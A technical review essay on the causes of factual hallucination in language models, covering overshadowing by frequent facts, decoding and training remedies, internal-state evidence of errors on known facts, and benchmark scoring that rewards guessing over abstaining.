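Suppose someone asks for a famous African researcher in machine learning. Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, might have a probability of 0.40 with the word "African" in the prompt and 0.50 without it, while a correct name has 0.05 with it and 0.01 without it. Bengio's score is log(0.8), or −0.22, and the correct name's is log(5), or 1.61. The correct name wins although it was much less probable. (The probabilities are invented, but one version of the Qwen model did name Bengio in answer to this question.)

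The researchers compared CoDA with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Besides their own data, they used two public tests in which the model has to depart from something it has memorised. In MemoTrap, the model has to end a familiar proverb with a different word, such as "Actions speak louder than thoughts". In NQ-Swap, it has to answer a question according to a document in which the real answer has been replaced.

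| Test | Llama 2, greedy | Llama 2, CoDA | Mistral, greedy | Mistral, CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoTrap proverbs | 28.8% | 41.9% | 31.3% | 42.5% |
| NQ-Swap | 8.5% | 26.8% | 12.6% | 27.7% |
| Times of invented events | 41.4% | 65.0% | 39.5% | 61.2% |
| Random tokens | 20.8% | 46.8% | 21.6% | 49.5% |

These large gains came on tests designed to produce overshadowing. On ordinary questions, CoDA made little difference to Llama 2. Accuracy rose from 56.0% to 56.3% on TriviaQA and from 22.1% to 24.3% on Natural Questions, but fell from 42.7% to 41.2% on the general knowledge test MMLU. Either overshadowing by a single word causes few of the errors on such questions, or CoDA often fails to detect it.

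### Lowering the probability of common wrong answers

PretrainRL changes the model itself. Liu and colleagues attribute factual hallucination to "low-probability truth" combined with "high-probability falsehood", and they try to correct both by continuing the training of a base model. They first collect the wrong answers that the model most often produces for each type of question. For each question, they then pair the right answer with five of these wrong ones and train with direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss is

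−log σ(β(Δ_right − Δ_wrong))

Δ is the change in an answer's log-probability since this training began, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the right answer becomes more probable relative to the wrong one, so it can fall even if both become less probable, as long as the wrong answer's log-probability drops further. To prevent this, the researchers add the usual loss for predicting the next token of the correct statement.

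They tested the method on PopQA:

| Base model | Before | Trained on right answers only | PretrainRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 13.05% | 29.97% | 37.69% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 16.32% | 38.53% | 48.61% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 23.66% | 13.40% | 50.16% |

A Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters improved from 19.41% to 63.44% on PopQA. However, the researchers had trained the models on the PopQA questions and answers, repeating the set three times. The scores therefore measure how well the models learned those answers, not whether they became more reliable about other rare facts.

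For the two Qwen3 models in the table, training on the right answers alone produced about 69% of the gain, so most of the improvement came from extra exposure to the facts. Lowering the probability of common wrong answers added 8 to 10 points. DPO alone reduced the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 9.67%. Unlike the Qwen3 models, Llama 3 got worse when trained only on right answers, and the paper does not explain why.

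The results before training also suggest that in many errors, the model did not know the right answer and narrowly rank a more common one above it. Liu and colleagues had each model list its 50 most probable answers to a question. The smallest Qwen3 model's list included the right answer for only 31.6% of PopQA questions.

A correct answer's appearance in the list is weak evidence that the model has learned the fact. For the question "What is Yungay the capital of?", the right answer, Yungay Province, came 29th with a probability of about 6 × 10^−33. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a latent memory of the fact, but the model could have formed the answer by repeating "Yungay" from the question.

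PretrainRL had modest side effects on the smallest model, whose score fell from 83.62% to 80.97% on the school mathematics test GSM8K and from 71.80% to 66.07% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The study did not vary the balance of the original pretraining text, so it is more a test of a remedy for overshadowing than of the claim that imbalance causes factual errors.

### Memorised statements that mislead

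In overshadowing, strong memory of one thing causes an error about another. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) had earlier found, in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, that a model's memory of a statement can also cause an error about that same statement. They gave models a premise and asked whether a conclusion followed from it. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not.

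The researchers replaced the premises in a standard test with random ones about the same people or things, so that the conclusions almost never followed. They also asked each model separately whether the conclusion was true. GPT-3.5 wrongly accepted 41.3% of the inferences whose conclusions it labelled true and 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA-65B and 2.0 for PaLM-540B. These two are base models, so the tendency must arise in pretraining. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true hardly helped.

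Greater exposure to a name helps models answer factual questions, but it made them worse at recognising valid inferences. When the researchers changed the names in valid inferences but kept the logic, the share GPT-3.5 accepted fell from 92.3% to 66.5% with rare names and to 55.3% with common ones.

McKenna and colleagues attribute these errors to memorised training text, but they inferred the memorisation from the models' answers and did not search the text. A model can also classify a statement as true because it follows from other things the model has learned. The conclusions were often true, and the error was to claim that they followed from the premise. This is a different kind of hallucination from the invented facts that Niimi mainly discusses.

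Later work tries to reduce or exploit the problem. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, have a model rewrite a premise as several statements it already considers true, then combine its answers about them. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, fine-tune models on valid inferences involving untrue statements, so that remembering the conclusion doesn't help.

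That kind of training can strengthen another shortcut that McKenna and colleagues had found. Models accept an inference more readily when the verb in the conclusion is more common than the verb in the premise. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) explain in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* that this often works because general verbs are more common than specific ones, and a specific action implies the general one, as whispering implies talking. On a scale where 100 is perfect, Llama 3 70B scored 84.25 when relying on verb frequency would give the right answer and 70.55 when it would give the wrong one. After fine-tuning on inferences that contradict real-world facts, the gap widened in all four models they tested, from 8.08 to 24.82 points for Mistral.

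Strong memories caused errors in these experiments, although on Niimi's account a well-memorised fact should be unlikely to lead to errors. The single-mechanism version can accommodate this result in the same way as the false journals in Niimi's later study. In that case, however, repeating a fact may reduce errors about that fact while increasing errors about similar ones, and an experiment that tests only the repeated fact would miss the increase.

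## Evidence from inside models and from errors on facts they know

Overshadowing affects facts that are scarce compared with their competitors. Errors about facts that a model has been shown to know support the separate-failures view more strongly, because scarcity doesn't obviously explain why a model answers a question correctly six times and then gets it wrong. However, it is hard to decide when a model "knows" a fact, and the main studies of such errors each use a different test.

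### Questions a model usually gets right

Simhi and colleagues asked the model each question six times, with three worked examples in the prompt. They took its most probable answer once and sampled an answer the other five times. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if none were, and set aside the rest. They then asked the questions about known facts again with a different prompt.

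Some of the new prompts should have been harmless. One asked for entirely factual and precise answers, and another asked for help in the voice of an invented persona. A third contained typing errors and described a student who only needed to pass a test. The harshest prompt placed three other questions with wrong answers before the real question.

With these prompts, three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters got 4% to 24% of the known questions wrong. The wrong examples led to the most errors (11–24%), but even the request for factual answers led to errors on 4–12%. Mistral had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but put it in the Pacific after that request.

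Simhi and colleagues then added an instruction to be factual and precise regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected 9–51% of the errors on known facts but only 1–3% of those on unknown ones. Part of that difference is probably luck. They had chosen known questions that the model got wrong with one particular prompt, and almost any rewording would correct some of those answers, although it couldn't supply a fact that the model lacks.

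Six correct answers are also weaker evidence of knowledge than they seem. If a model gets a question right 90% of the time and the attempts are independent, it will get all six right 53% of the time. So the model probably already got some of the "known" facts wrong occasionally.

### Right answers that a model ranks highly but does not give

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by ranking. They collect right and wrong answers to a question, score them all, and calculate

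K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

A model knows the fact perfectly if K is 1. The scores can come from the probabilities the model gives its answers, or from a simple classifier that uses the model's internal state as it processes the question and an answer. If the classifier ranks answers better than any score based on the probabilities, the model has "hidden knowledge".

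They tested three models with about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The average K from the classifier was 40% higher than the best K from the probabilities, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" almost none, but the classifier ranked "Volvo Buses" first. With only four wrong candidates, a random ranking would put a given right answer above all of them one time in five, so some of the 9% may be luck.

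Hidden knowledge also explains only a minority of the errors. The models' most probable answers were right 21.2% of the time. If the right answer had always been among the candidates and the classifier had chosen among them, accuracy would have been 32.0%, which would have reduced the number of errors by about a seventh.

A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers, and the state after the last layer determines the score of each possible next token. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for the right answer in earlier layers. They put 500 questions from PopQA to eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and kept the cases in which the first token of the right answer did not score highest. They called an error readable if, in the middle layers, that token outscored the first tokens of up to eight other answers of the same type, such as other cities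 for a birthplace.

The right answer could be read from the model's layers in 23% to 43% of the errors, depending on the model and on which of three methods was used. But a token would outrank eight others by chance one time in nine, and a probe trained on random labels flagged 10–15% of the errors. The same probe trained on the correct labels flagged 14 to 21 percentage points more, and this difference is a better estimate of how often the layers held a trace of the right answer.

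Ranking the correct answer above eight wrong ones doesn't require much knowledge either. A model that has learned only that someone born in Warsaw came from Poland could rank Warsaw above eight cities in other countries and still be unable to name it as the birthplace.

A comparison that holds the fact constant gives better evidence. For 18 to 45 questions per model, Ruscio and Thompson found one prompt format that produced the right answer and another that did not. They copied the model's internal state, about three-quarters of the way through the network, from the successful run into the failing one. This made the right token the model's top prediction in 56–89% of cases, compared with 0–12% when the state came from a different question. Both runs used the same model and the same fact, so how often the fact appeared in training can't explain why only one failed.

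They also raised the right token's final score to a level typical of correct answers. The token then ranked first in 83–92% of all the errors, and readable errors were no easier to repair than the rest. The method is impractical because it requires knowing the answer in advance, and the models then completed the answer correctly in only 31–38% of cases.

### Facts that a model knows separately but fails to combine

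A model can also know all the relevant facts and still fail to combine them. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists except for a final detail that ruled one out. Models had to choose between the two names without searching the web. The researchers also asked them separately about the decisive fact for each scientist.

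Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. In 36–80% of the errors, the model had answered both separate questions correctly, and in at most 5.5% it had got both wrong. When the prompt included profiles of the two scientists, six of the eight model settings made no errors. The models could therefore compare the scientists, but did not reliably use what they knew when doing so.

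Missing knowledge still made errors much more likely. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 answered both separate questions correctly for 87% of the descriptions. It chose the wrong scientist in 6% of those cases and in 37% of the others. Known facts accounted for more than half of its errors, mainly because it knew most of the facts.

Hu and colleagues explain the errors as competition between what the prompt supports and what is common in pretraining. In their example, someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, because people usually walk short distances, even though the car has to be at the car wash. Four models had error rates between 3.6% and 36.4% on 500 such choices.

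They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the model favours the more frequent association. One assumption is that the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two candidates, so the theorem largely assumes its own conclusion. It describes how such errors could arise but is not independent evidence that they do.

| Study | Test of knowing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simhi and colleagues | Right answer in six attempts out of six | 4–24% of known questions answered wrongly with a new prompt |
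| Gekhman and colleagues | Internal classifier ranks the right answer above all wrong ones | 9% of questions known but never answered correctly in 1,000 attempts |
| Ruscio and Thompson | Right token beats up to eight rivals in the middle layers | 23–43% of errors, against 10–15% for a control |
| Hu and colleagues | Both relevant facts right in separate questions | 36–80% of errors |

### Familiar names and missing facts

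A chatbot can avoid inventing a fact by declining to answer, so some hallucinations happen because something prevents it from declining. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default because a group of internal features (patterns of activity with a recognisable meaning) promotes the response that it lacks the information. When a question is about someone the model knows well, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people suppress this default and the model answers. The name "Michael Batkin" does not activate those features strongly enough, so the model declines.

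The error occurs when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact. Recognising the name suppresses the answer "I don't know", and the model then produces the most plausible answer it can. When researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. For a less well-known researcher, it replied that it could not name a paper with confidence. The invented references in Niimi's study, which often combine real authors with titles they might have written, could arise in the same way.

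Anthropic tested the explanation by activating the features for known answers during the question about Batkin, and the model replied that he plays chess. The evidence comes from a few prompts, and the researchers had to change the features far more than they normally vary, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar signals in the open Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large set. They counted a player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men" activated a feature for unknown names.

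Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smallest Gemma model decline almost every question, including one about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature made the model decline much less often. The effects were weaker in the larger models. The researchers found these features in base models, but the features also influenced the chat versions, which suggests that post-training uses a signal pretraining has already created.

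Ferrando and colleagues also found that the unknown-name feature reduces attention to the name in later parts of the network. Attention heads are parallel units that determine which earlier tokens the network uses. Some of them normally copy facts about a person from the name to the place where the answer begins, and they copy less when they attend less to the name. Familiarity with the name therefore affects both whether the model answers and how much it recalls.

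This mechanism depends on how often the training text contains a person's name and how often it contains the particular fact. Suppose the name appears 5,000 times but the person's birthday appears only twice. The model answers because the name is familiar, but the toy formula gives the right date a probability of only 0.09. For somebody who never appears, the model declines to answer. Hallucination in a chatbot could therefore rise as a person becomes better known, and fall only once the particular facts are common too. This would contradict the prediction that errors fall steadily with exposure, but it would be a clear case of uneven coverage causing hallucination.

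The combination of a familiar name and a missing fact is harder to study than familiarity itself. Ferrando and colleagues did not isolate this combination, because they defined known names by the facts the model got right. The most direct evidence is still Anthropic's few cases.

More recent work studies the general choice between answering and declining. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) locates components that contribute to this choice and separates it from refusing harmful requests. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that very few neurons carry the signal that a question is ambiguous. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that a system that declines whenever a name seems unfamiliar will decline more often about long-tail subjects. It may therefore withhold facts that the model knows about obscure people.

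### Errors that use the same steps as correct recall

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's internal states can be used to tell some errors from correct recall, but not others. If hallucination and correct recall were separate processes, the internal states should show which one is taking place.

Earlier work had divided the recall of a fact into three steps. For the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of", the early layers gather information about Obama at the position of his name. Attention in the middle layers then carries this information to the end of the prompt, and the upper layers select the answer from it. A model might wrongly answer "Chicago", a city it strongly associates with Obama. For a little-known person called Brenda Johnston, it might answer "Portland" without drawing on any information about her.

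Cheang and colleagues told these errors apart by blocking attention to the name and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B answered 3,506 of 12,293 questions correctly and made 1,406 associated errors (16% of its errors) and 7,381 unassociated ones.

Associated errors closely resembled correct answers at all three steps. The internal state at the name was about as strong, attention carried about as much information from it, and the states at the end of the sentence overlapped. For unassociated errors, the signals were weaker and the model spread its probability over many possible answers. The similarity in attention is partly a result of how the researchers sorted the errors, but changing the states at the name and at the end of the sentence showed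 the same pattern.

Detectors that read internal states therefore find unassociated errors much more easily than associated ones. In the study, a detector's score is the probability that it rates a random error as more suspicious than a random correct answer, so guessing would score 0.5. For LLaMA, the scores were 0.91–0.93 for unassociated errors and 0.58–0.69 for associated ones. Using the answer's probability or the subject's popularity to detect associated errors worked no better than guessing.

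Training LLaMA to decline questions had the same problem. When trained on questions that had led to unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind. But it declined 28% of questions that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of questions it had answered correctly, so it did not distinguish between these two groups. When trained on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

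Associated errors are the best evidence from inside models for the single-mechanism version, because remembering and misremembering use the same internal mechanisms in these cases. Niimi instead emphasises errors about obscure subjects, where the model guesses because it knows little. The internal states behind those errors look different from those behind correct recall.

That difference may be one of degree. Reliance on the name is measured on a continuous scale, and the dividing line is the average for correct answers, so some correct answers must fall below it. A network that carries out the same three steps with little information about the subject would also produce weak signals and widely spread probabilities, as the toy formula does over the calendar when *n* is small. The experiment can't distinguish this from a separate process, and it tested only recall of facts, not recitation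 of passages.

### Changing one fault and measuring the other

If the single-mechanism version is right, disabling recital should lead to more factual errors. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, carried out the first half of that test, disabling recital. They gave each attention head an on–off switch and searched for a setting that turned off many heads without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text. They changed none of the model's other parameters.

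The table shows the results for heads chosen using Wikipedia text. A passage counts as recited if the model continues its first 32 tokens with exactly the next 32. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

| Model | Heads removed | Passages recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 729 of 1,200 | 5,540 → 473 | 10.08 → 9.16 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 396 of 1,024 | 20,000 → 2,875 | 7.56 → 7.32 |
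| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 374 of 1,024 | 20,000 → 3,500 | 6.90 → 6.73 |

They also chose heads to remove using LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Removing these heads changed accuracy by no more than about half a percentage point in all three models and reduced recital by 44–80%, depending on the model and passage length. Removing the same number of heads at random usually reduced recital by a similar amount, but it severely damaged the models, raising GPT-2 XL's perplexity on the Wikipedia text to 146.82.

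The effect was fairly specific to memorised text. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the gap between the scores of the two most likely tokens fell from 8.79 to 3.60 on memorised passages but only from 2.01 to 1.86 on others. This is good evidence that a model can lose much of its word-for-word recitation and still predict language in general.

The study did not measure factual errors, so it does not show that recital can disappear without more hallucination. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro acknowledge that their two benchmarks may not reflect factual recall. Attention heads carry facts from a name to the answer, so removing many of them might damage recall. But recall might survive, because earlier research suggests that models store much of their factual knowledge in the feed-forward layers, which the researchers left intact.

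The fall in recital also exaggerates how much the models forgot, because one wrong token spoils a recital even if it changes no fact in the passage. The 2.8-billion-parameter model still recited 14% of its passages. If errors were independent, a model that got each token right with a probability of 0.94 would do about as well over 32 tokens. Testing the pruned Pythia models on PopQA would show whether they also make more factual errors. Pythia's training data are public, so researchers could compare the results with exposure counts.

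Other experiments changed whether models hallucinated but did not test recital. Activating the features for known answers made Claude invent a sport for Batkin without altering any stored fact. Changing the prompt had a similar effect on the known facts that Simhi and colleagues tested. These results show that the rate of hallucination can change while a model's memory stays the same. They don't show that recital would have stayed the same, since a different prompt can change that too.

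*Characterizing Context Memorization and Hallucination of Language Models*, by Flemings, Zhang and colleagues, measured both memorisation and hallucination, but in summaries of text in the prompt, where a model can copy its source or contradict it. Improving Llama 3's score on a standard measure of summary quality by 10% required 1.5 times as much copying. This trade-off concerns how closely a model follows a document in its prompt, so it is weak evidence about facts learned in pretraining.

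### Whether poor recall is a result of low exposure

Defenders of the shared-cause claim can reply that a model recalls a fact unreliably because the fact appeared too rarely in its training data. On this account, each exposure widens the margin by which the model favours the right answer over the alternatives, and changing the prompt shifts that margin up or down. If the shifts followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the model would get a fact with an average margin of 0.5 wrong on 31% of prompts, and a fact with an average margin of 2 wrong on only 2%. The model could get either fact right in a test that used one prompt, but it would often get the weaker one wrong with another.

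This explanation accounts well for hidden knowledge. Recognising a fact takes less storage than producing it, so a model with a partial memory of an answer could rank it first in a short list but never generate it. The explanation also fits the results for unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues grouped subjects by Wikipedia page views and found that these errors made up 94% of answers about the least popular subjects and 34% of those about the most popular.

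Associated errors, by contrast, rose from 1% of answers in the least popular group to 14% in the most popular. The models made about 20 associated errors for every 100 correct answers in the least popular group and 27 in the most popular, although the first figure is rough because of rounding. Greater popularity made the models use what they had learned about a subject more often, but not more accurately. Overall accuracy still rose from 5% to 52%, as the predictive version requires.

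Low exposure to a particular fact might explain errors about famous people, even though models have seen plenty of text about the people themselves. Obama's name may appear with Chicago more often than with Honolulu, which would make the error a form of overshadowing. Cheang and colleagues did not count these pairings, and page views don't measure them.

The wrong scientist was the better known of the two in 61% of the scientist questions, but in only 45–57% of the errors. If models simply favoured famous names, the share among errors should have been above 61%. Models also made fewer errors when either scientist was among the most famous 1%. For GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, the error rate fell from 10.9% to 5.1%. Hu and colleagues suspect that the errors come from narrower associations, such as those between a person and an award, but they could not count these associations because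 the companies do not publish their training data.

The frequency of individual words seems to play only a small part. Ruscio and Thompson found that in 67–82% of errors, the wrong token scored higher than the right one even when they averaged the model's final state over all the questions. Scores from this average state were higher for tokens common in ordinary text. But when they removed the component of the final state linked to word frequency, the right token came first in only 2–5% of the errors.

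The reply about low exposure is therefore plausible but largely untested. Testing it requires an independent measure of exposure, because otherwise any failure of recall could count as proof that exposure was too low. The four studies of errors on known facts used models whose developers do not publish their training data, so none could provide this measure. Researchers could repeat the six-attempt test on an open model such as OLMo and count the training documents that state each known fact. If the reply is right, errors with new prompts should become rare as that count rises. If these errors remain common even for facts stated in thousands of documents, more exposure would not fix them.

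## Why models guess instead of declining to answer

A model that lacks a fact can decline to answer rather than risk a false statement. Models that get similar numbers of questions right differ greatly in how often they decline. Kalai and colleagues argue, in their 2025 preprint and the version *Nature* published in 2026, that models keep guessing because the usual tests reward guessing.

### The reward for guessing

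Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of being right, guessing adds *p* points on average, so it raises the expected score whenever *p* is above zero. Suppose a model is asked for the birthdays of 3,650 people and has never seen any of them. If it guesses every time, it scores about ten points and makes about 3,640 false statements. A model that declined every time would make no false statements but would rank lower.

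Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, including the science test GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine of them grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade responses from 1 to 10, but under its guidelines "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains falsehoods. Searching the web doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises a model's expected score when the search finds nothing useful.

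This account explains why guessing persists through post-training, not why it begins. A base model already guesses, for the reasons given in the pretraining theorems. Benchmarks affect hallucination only by influencing what developers train for and which versions they release. Kalai and colleagues show that guessing gets a higher score on average than declining to answer under the usual grading, but they don't show that a developer made a model guess more in order to score well.

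### Scoring with a penalty for errors

Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the rule in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is zero when *p* = *t* and increases with *p*, so answering raises the average score only when the model's confidence exceeds *t*. With *t* = 0.75, an error loses 3 points (the preprint prints 2, which doesn't fit its own formula). A model that is 80% confident should then answer, because its average score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. With *t* = 0.9, an error loses 9 points, and the same answer would lose 1 point on average. Ordinary right-or-wrong scoring has *t* = 0, so errors lose no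 points.

The toy formula for birthdays shows how much the threshold can matter. If the model's confidence equals the probability it gives the right date, answering starts to pay at these exposure counts:

| Threshold *t* | Cost of an error | Exposures before answering pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 180 |

With no threshold, a model that samples its answers makes the most errors about birthdays it has never seen. With a threshold of 0.5, it makes no errors about birthdays that appeared fewer than 20 times, because it declines to answer those questions. Its error rate jumps to 50% at 20 exposures, then falls to 17% at 100 and 2% at 1,000. The model has stored the same knowledge in both cases, but with the threshold its error rate is highest for facts with moderate exposure.

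Deciding whether to answer can be harder for a model with partial knowledge than for one with none. In an example from OpenAI's summary of the paper, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with some knowledge of the language has to estimate its confidence.

Kalai and colleagues want the confidence threshold stated in each question because otherwise no single model is best, unless it is always right. A model that often declines to answer scores better than one that usually guesses if errors are penalised heavily, but worse if the penalty is small. When the threshold is stated, one model can do well in both cases by adjusting when it declines. The choice of threshold is still somewhat arbitrary. In lecture notes, Kalai and colleagues point out that misjudging a lift's capacity is worse than misreading an acronym. They also mention an evaluation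 Anthropic used in 2026 that subtracts one point per error, which makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence whatever the subject.

### Similar accuracy, very different error rates

OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how far accuracy and error can come apart. Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's smaller models:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
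|---|---|---|
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

o4-mini ranks slightly above gpt-5-thinking-mini on a leaderboard sorted by accuracy. For every 100 questions, o4-mini answered 51 more, giving 2 more right answers and 49 more wrong ones.

Even gpt-5-thinking-mini answered too often by some standards. It was right on 46% of the questions it attempted, so with a penalty of one point per error it would score −4 out of 100. A model that declined everything would score 0. (o4-mini would score −51.)

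Although o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini have almost the same accuracy, they may not have the same amount of knowledge. Some of o4-mini's right answers may have been lucky guesses, and gpt-5-thinking-mini may have declined questions it would have got right. The two models were also trained differently, and OpenAI has not published the details. Still, the threefold difference in their errors suggests that a lack of knowledge alone doesn't determine how often a model hallucinates.

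### Telling models how they will be scored

Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with and without the scoring rules in the prompt, so each model could be compared with itself rather than with other models. The rules gave partial credit for declining, which has the same effect as a penalty for errors. If declining earns *t* points and an error earns nothing, answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above *t*.

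All four models declined more often when the prompt stated the rules, although their parameters and the training exposure behind their knowledge were unchanged. Declining more often doesn't by itself show that the models declined the right questions, since a model could decline at random.

The researchers also tried a simple way of reducing errors. The model answered each question twice and gave its first answer only if it judged that the two agreed. Otherwise it replied "I don't know". This lowered both the hallucination rate and accuracy. The double-checked version had a higher net score than the ordinary one when the prompt stated the rules, but a lower one when it didn't. A developer comparing models in the usual way would therefore have rejected the version that made fewer false statements.

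Suppose a model gives the right birthday a probability of 0.3 and spreads the rest evenly over the other 364 dates. Two samples will agree on the right date 9% of the time and on the same wrong date about 0.1% of the time. Accepting an answer only when both samples agree therefore removes nearly all of these scattered errors, along with most of the right answers.

If common text about Brand A has overshadowed the colour of Brand B's shoes, and the model gives the wrong colour a probability of 0.999, two samples will almost always agree and the check will miss the error. Such checks can detect scattered guesses about thinly covered facts, but not confident errors caused by a more common competing fact.

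### Current models on a test that counts abstention

Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced such a test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). It consists of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer does not lower it. Only three leading models scored above zero when the test appeared. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were each right on 39% of the questions, but Grok 4 was wrong on about 39% and GPT-5 on about 49%.

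The current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, also reports a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it either answered wrongly or declined to answer. On SimpleQA, it would be 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 99% for o4-mini.

The results below date from late October 2026 and come from the leaderboard and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The shares of wrong answers, Opus 5.5's accuracy and Fable 5.1's hallucination rate are calculated from the published scores.

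| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |

GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was also 50%. Among the four models in the table, the ones with more right answers also had more wrong ones. Fable 5.1 and Argon tie on net score only because the test deducts one point per error. If it deducted three, Argon would score about 42 and Fable 5.1 about 2.

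Newer versions of a model don't necessarily guess less. On the older set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 was right slightly more often than its predecessor, Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%), but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. As shares of all questions, right and wrong answers each rose by about 1.8 percentage points, so its net score stayed level.

Fable 5.1 was wrong on 22% of all questions, but its hallucination rate is 69% because the rate leaves out the questions it answered correctly. A model that answered everything and got 95% right would have a rate of 100%. The rate can even rise when a model improves. If Fable 5.1 correctly answered one more question in every hundred instead of declining it, its rate would rise from 22/32 (69%) to 22/31 (71%) with no new errors.

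Developers now have a reason to care about the hallucination rate, because Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in its main ranking of models and non-hallucination a weight of 5%. If the non-hallucination score is one minus the hallucination rate, a model with Argon's results would gain by attempting another question only when it is more than about 50% confident, and a model with Fable 5.1's results would lose very slightly even by answering correctly.

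At least one prominent leaderboard no longer rewards every guess, a change of the kind Kalai and colleagues asked for. Declining to answer at the right times can also improve a developer's ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes Argon's gains on an earlier version of the ranking partly to fewer hallucinations. But two of the Anthropic and OpenAI models that led the new version at its launch had hallucination rates of 50%, so a model can still rank near the top while guessing often.

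### Does coverage set the ignorance and post-training the guessing?

A defender of the shared-cause claim can accept all of this. On a two-stage account, knowledge density determines what a model doesn't know, and post-training determines whether the model admits it. The share of questions a model gets wrong is then a product:

share wrong = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

The first factor is 0.78 and 0.76 for the two models on SimpleQA, so nearly all the difference in their errors comes from the second. From Argon to Fable 5.1, the first factor falls from 0.52 to 0.32 while the second rises about seventeenfold. Among these models, the tendency to guess accounts for far more of the variation in errors than how much they know. Hallucination about concepts that don't exist also supports this, because it varies tenfold across models even though none of them has been exposed to those concepts.

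The split is useful, but the two stages are less independent than multiplying them suggests. Accuracy also depends on how often a model declines to answer, because it gets no point for declining a question it would have got right. Argon might have scored above 48% if it had declined fewer questions. Carbon may have got more answers right because it learned more facts, declined less often, or both.

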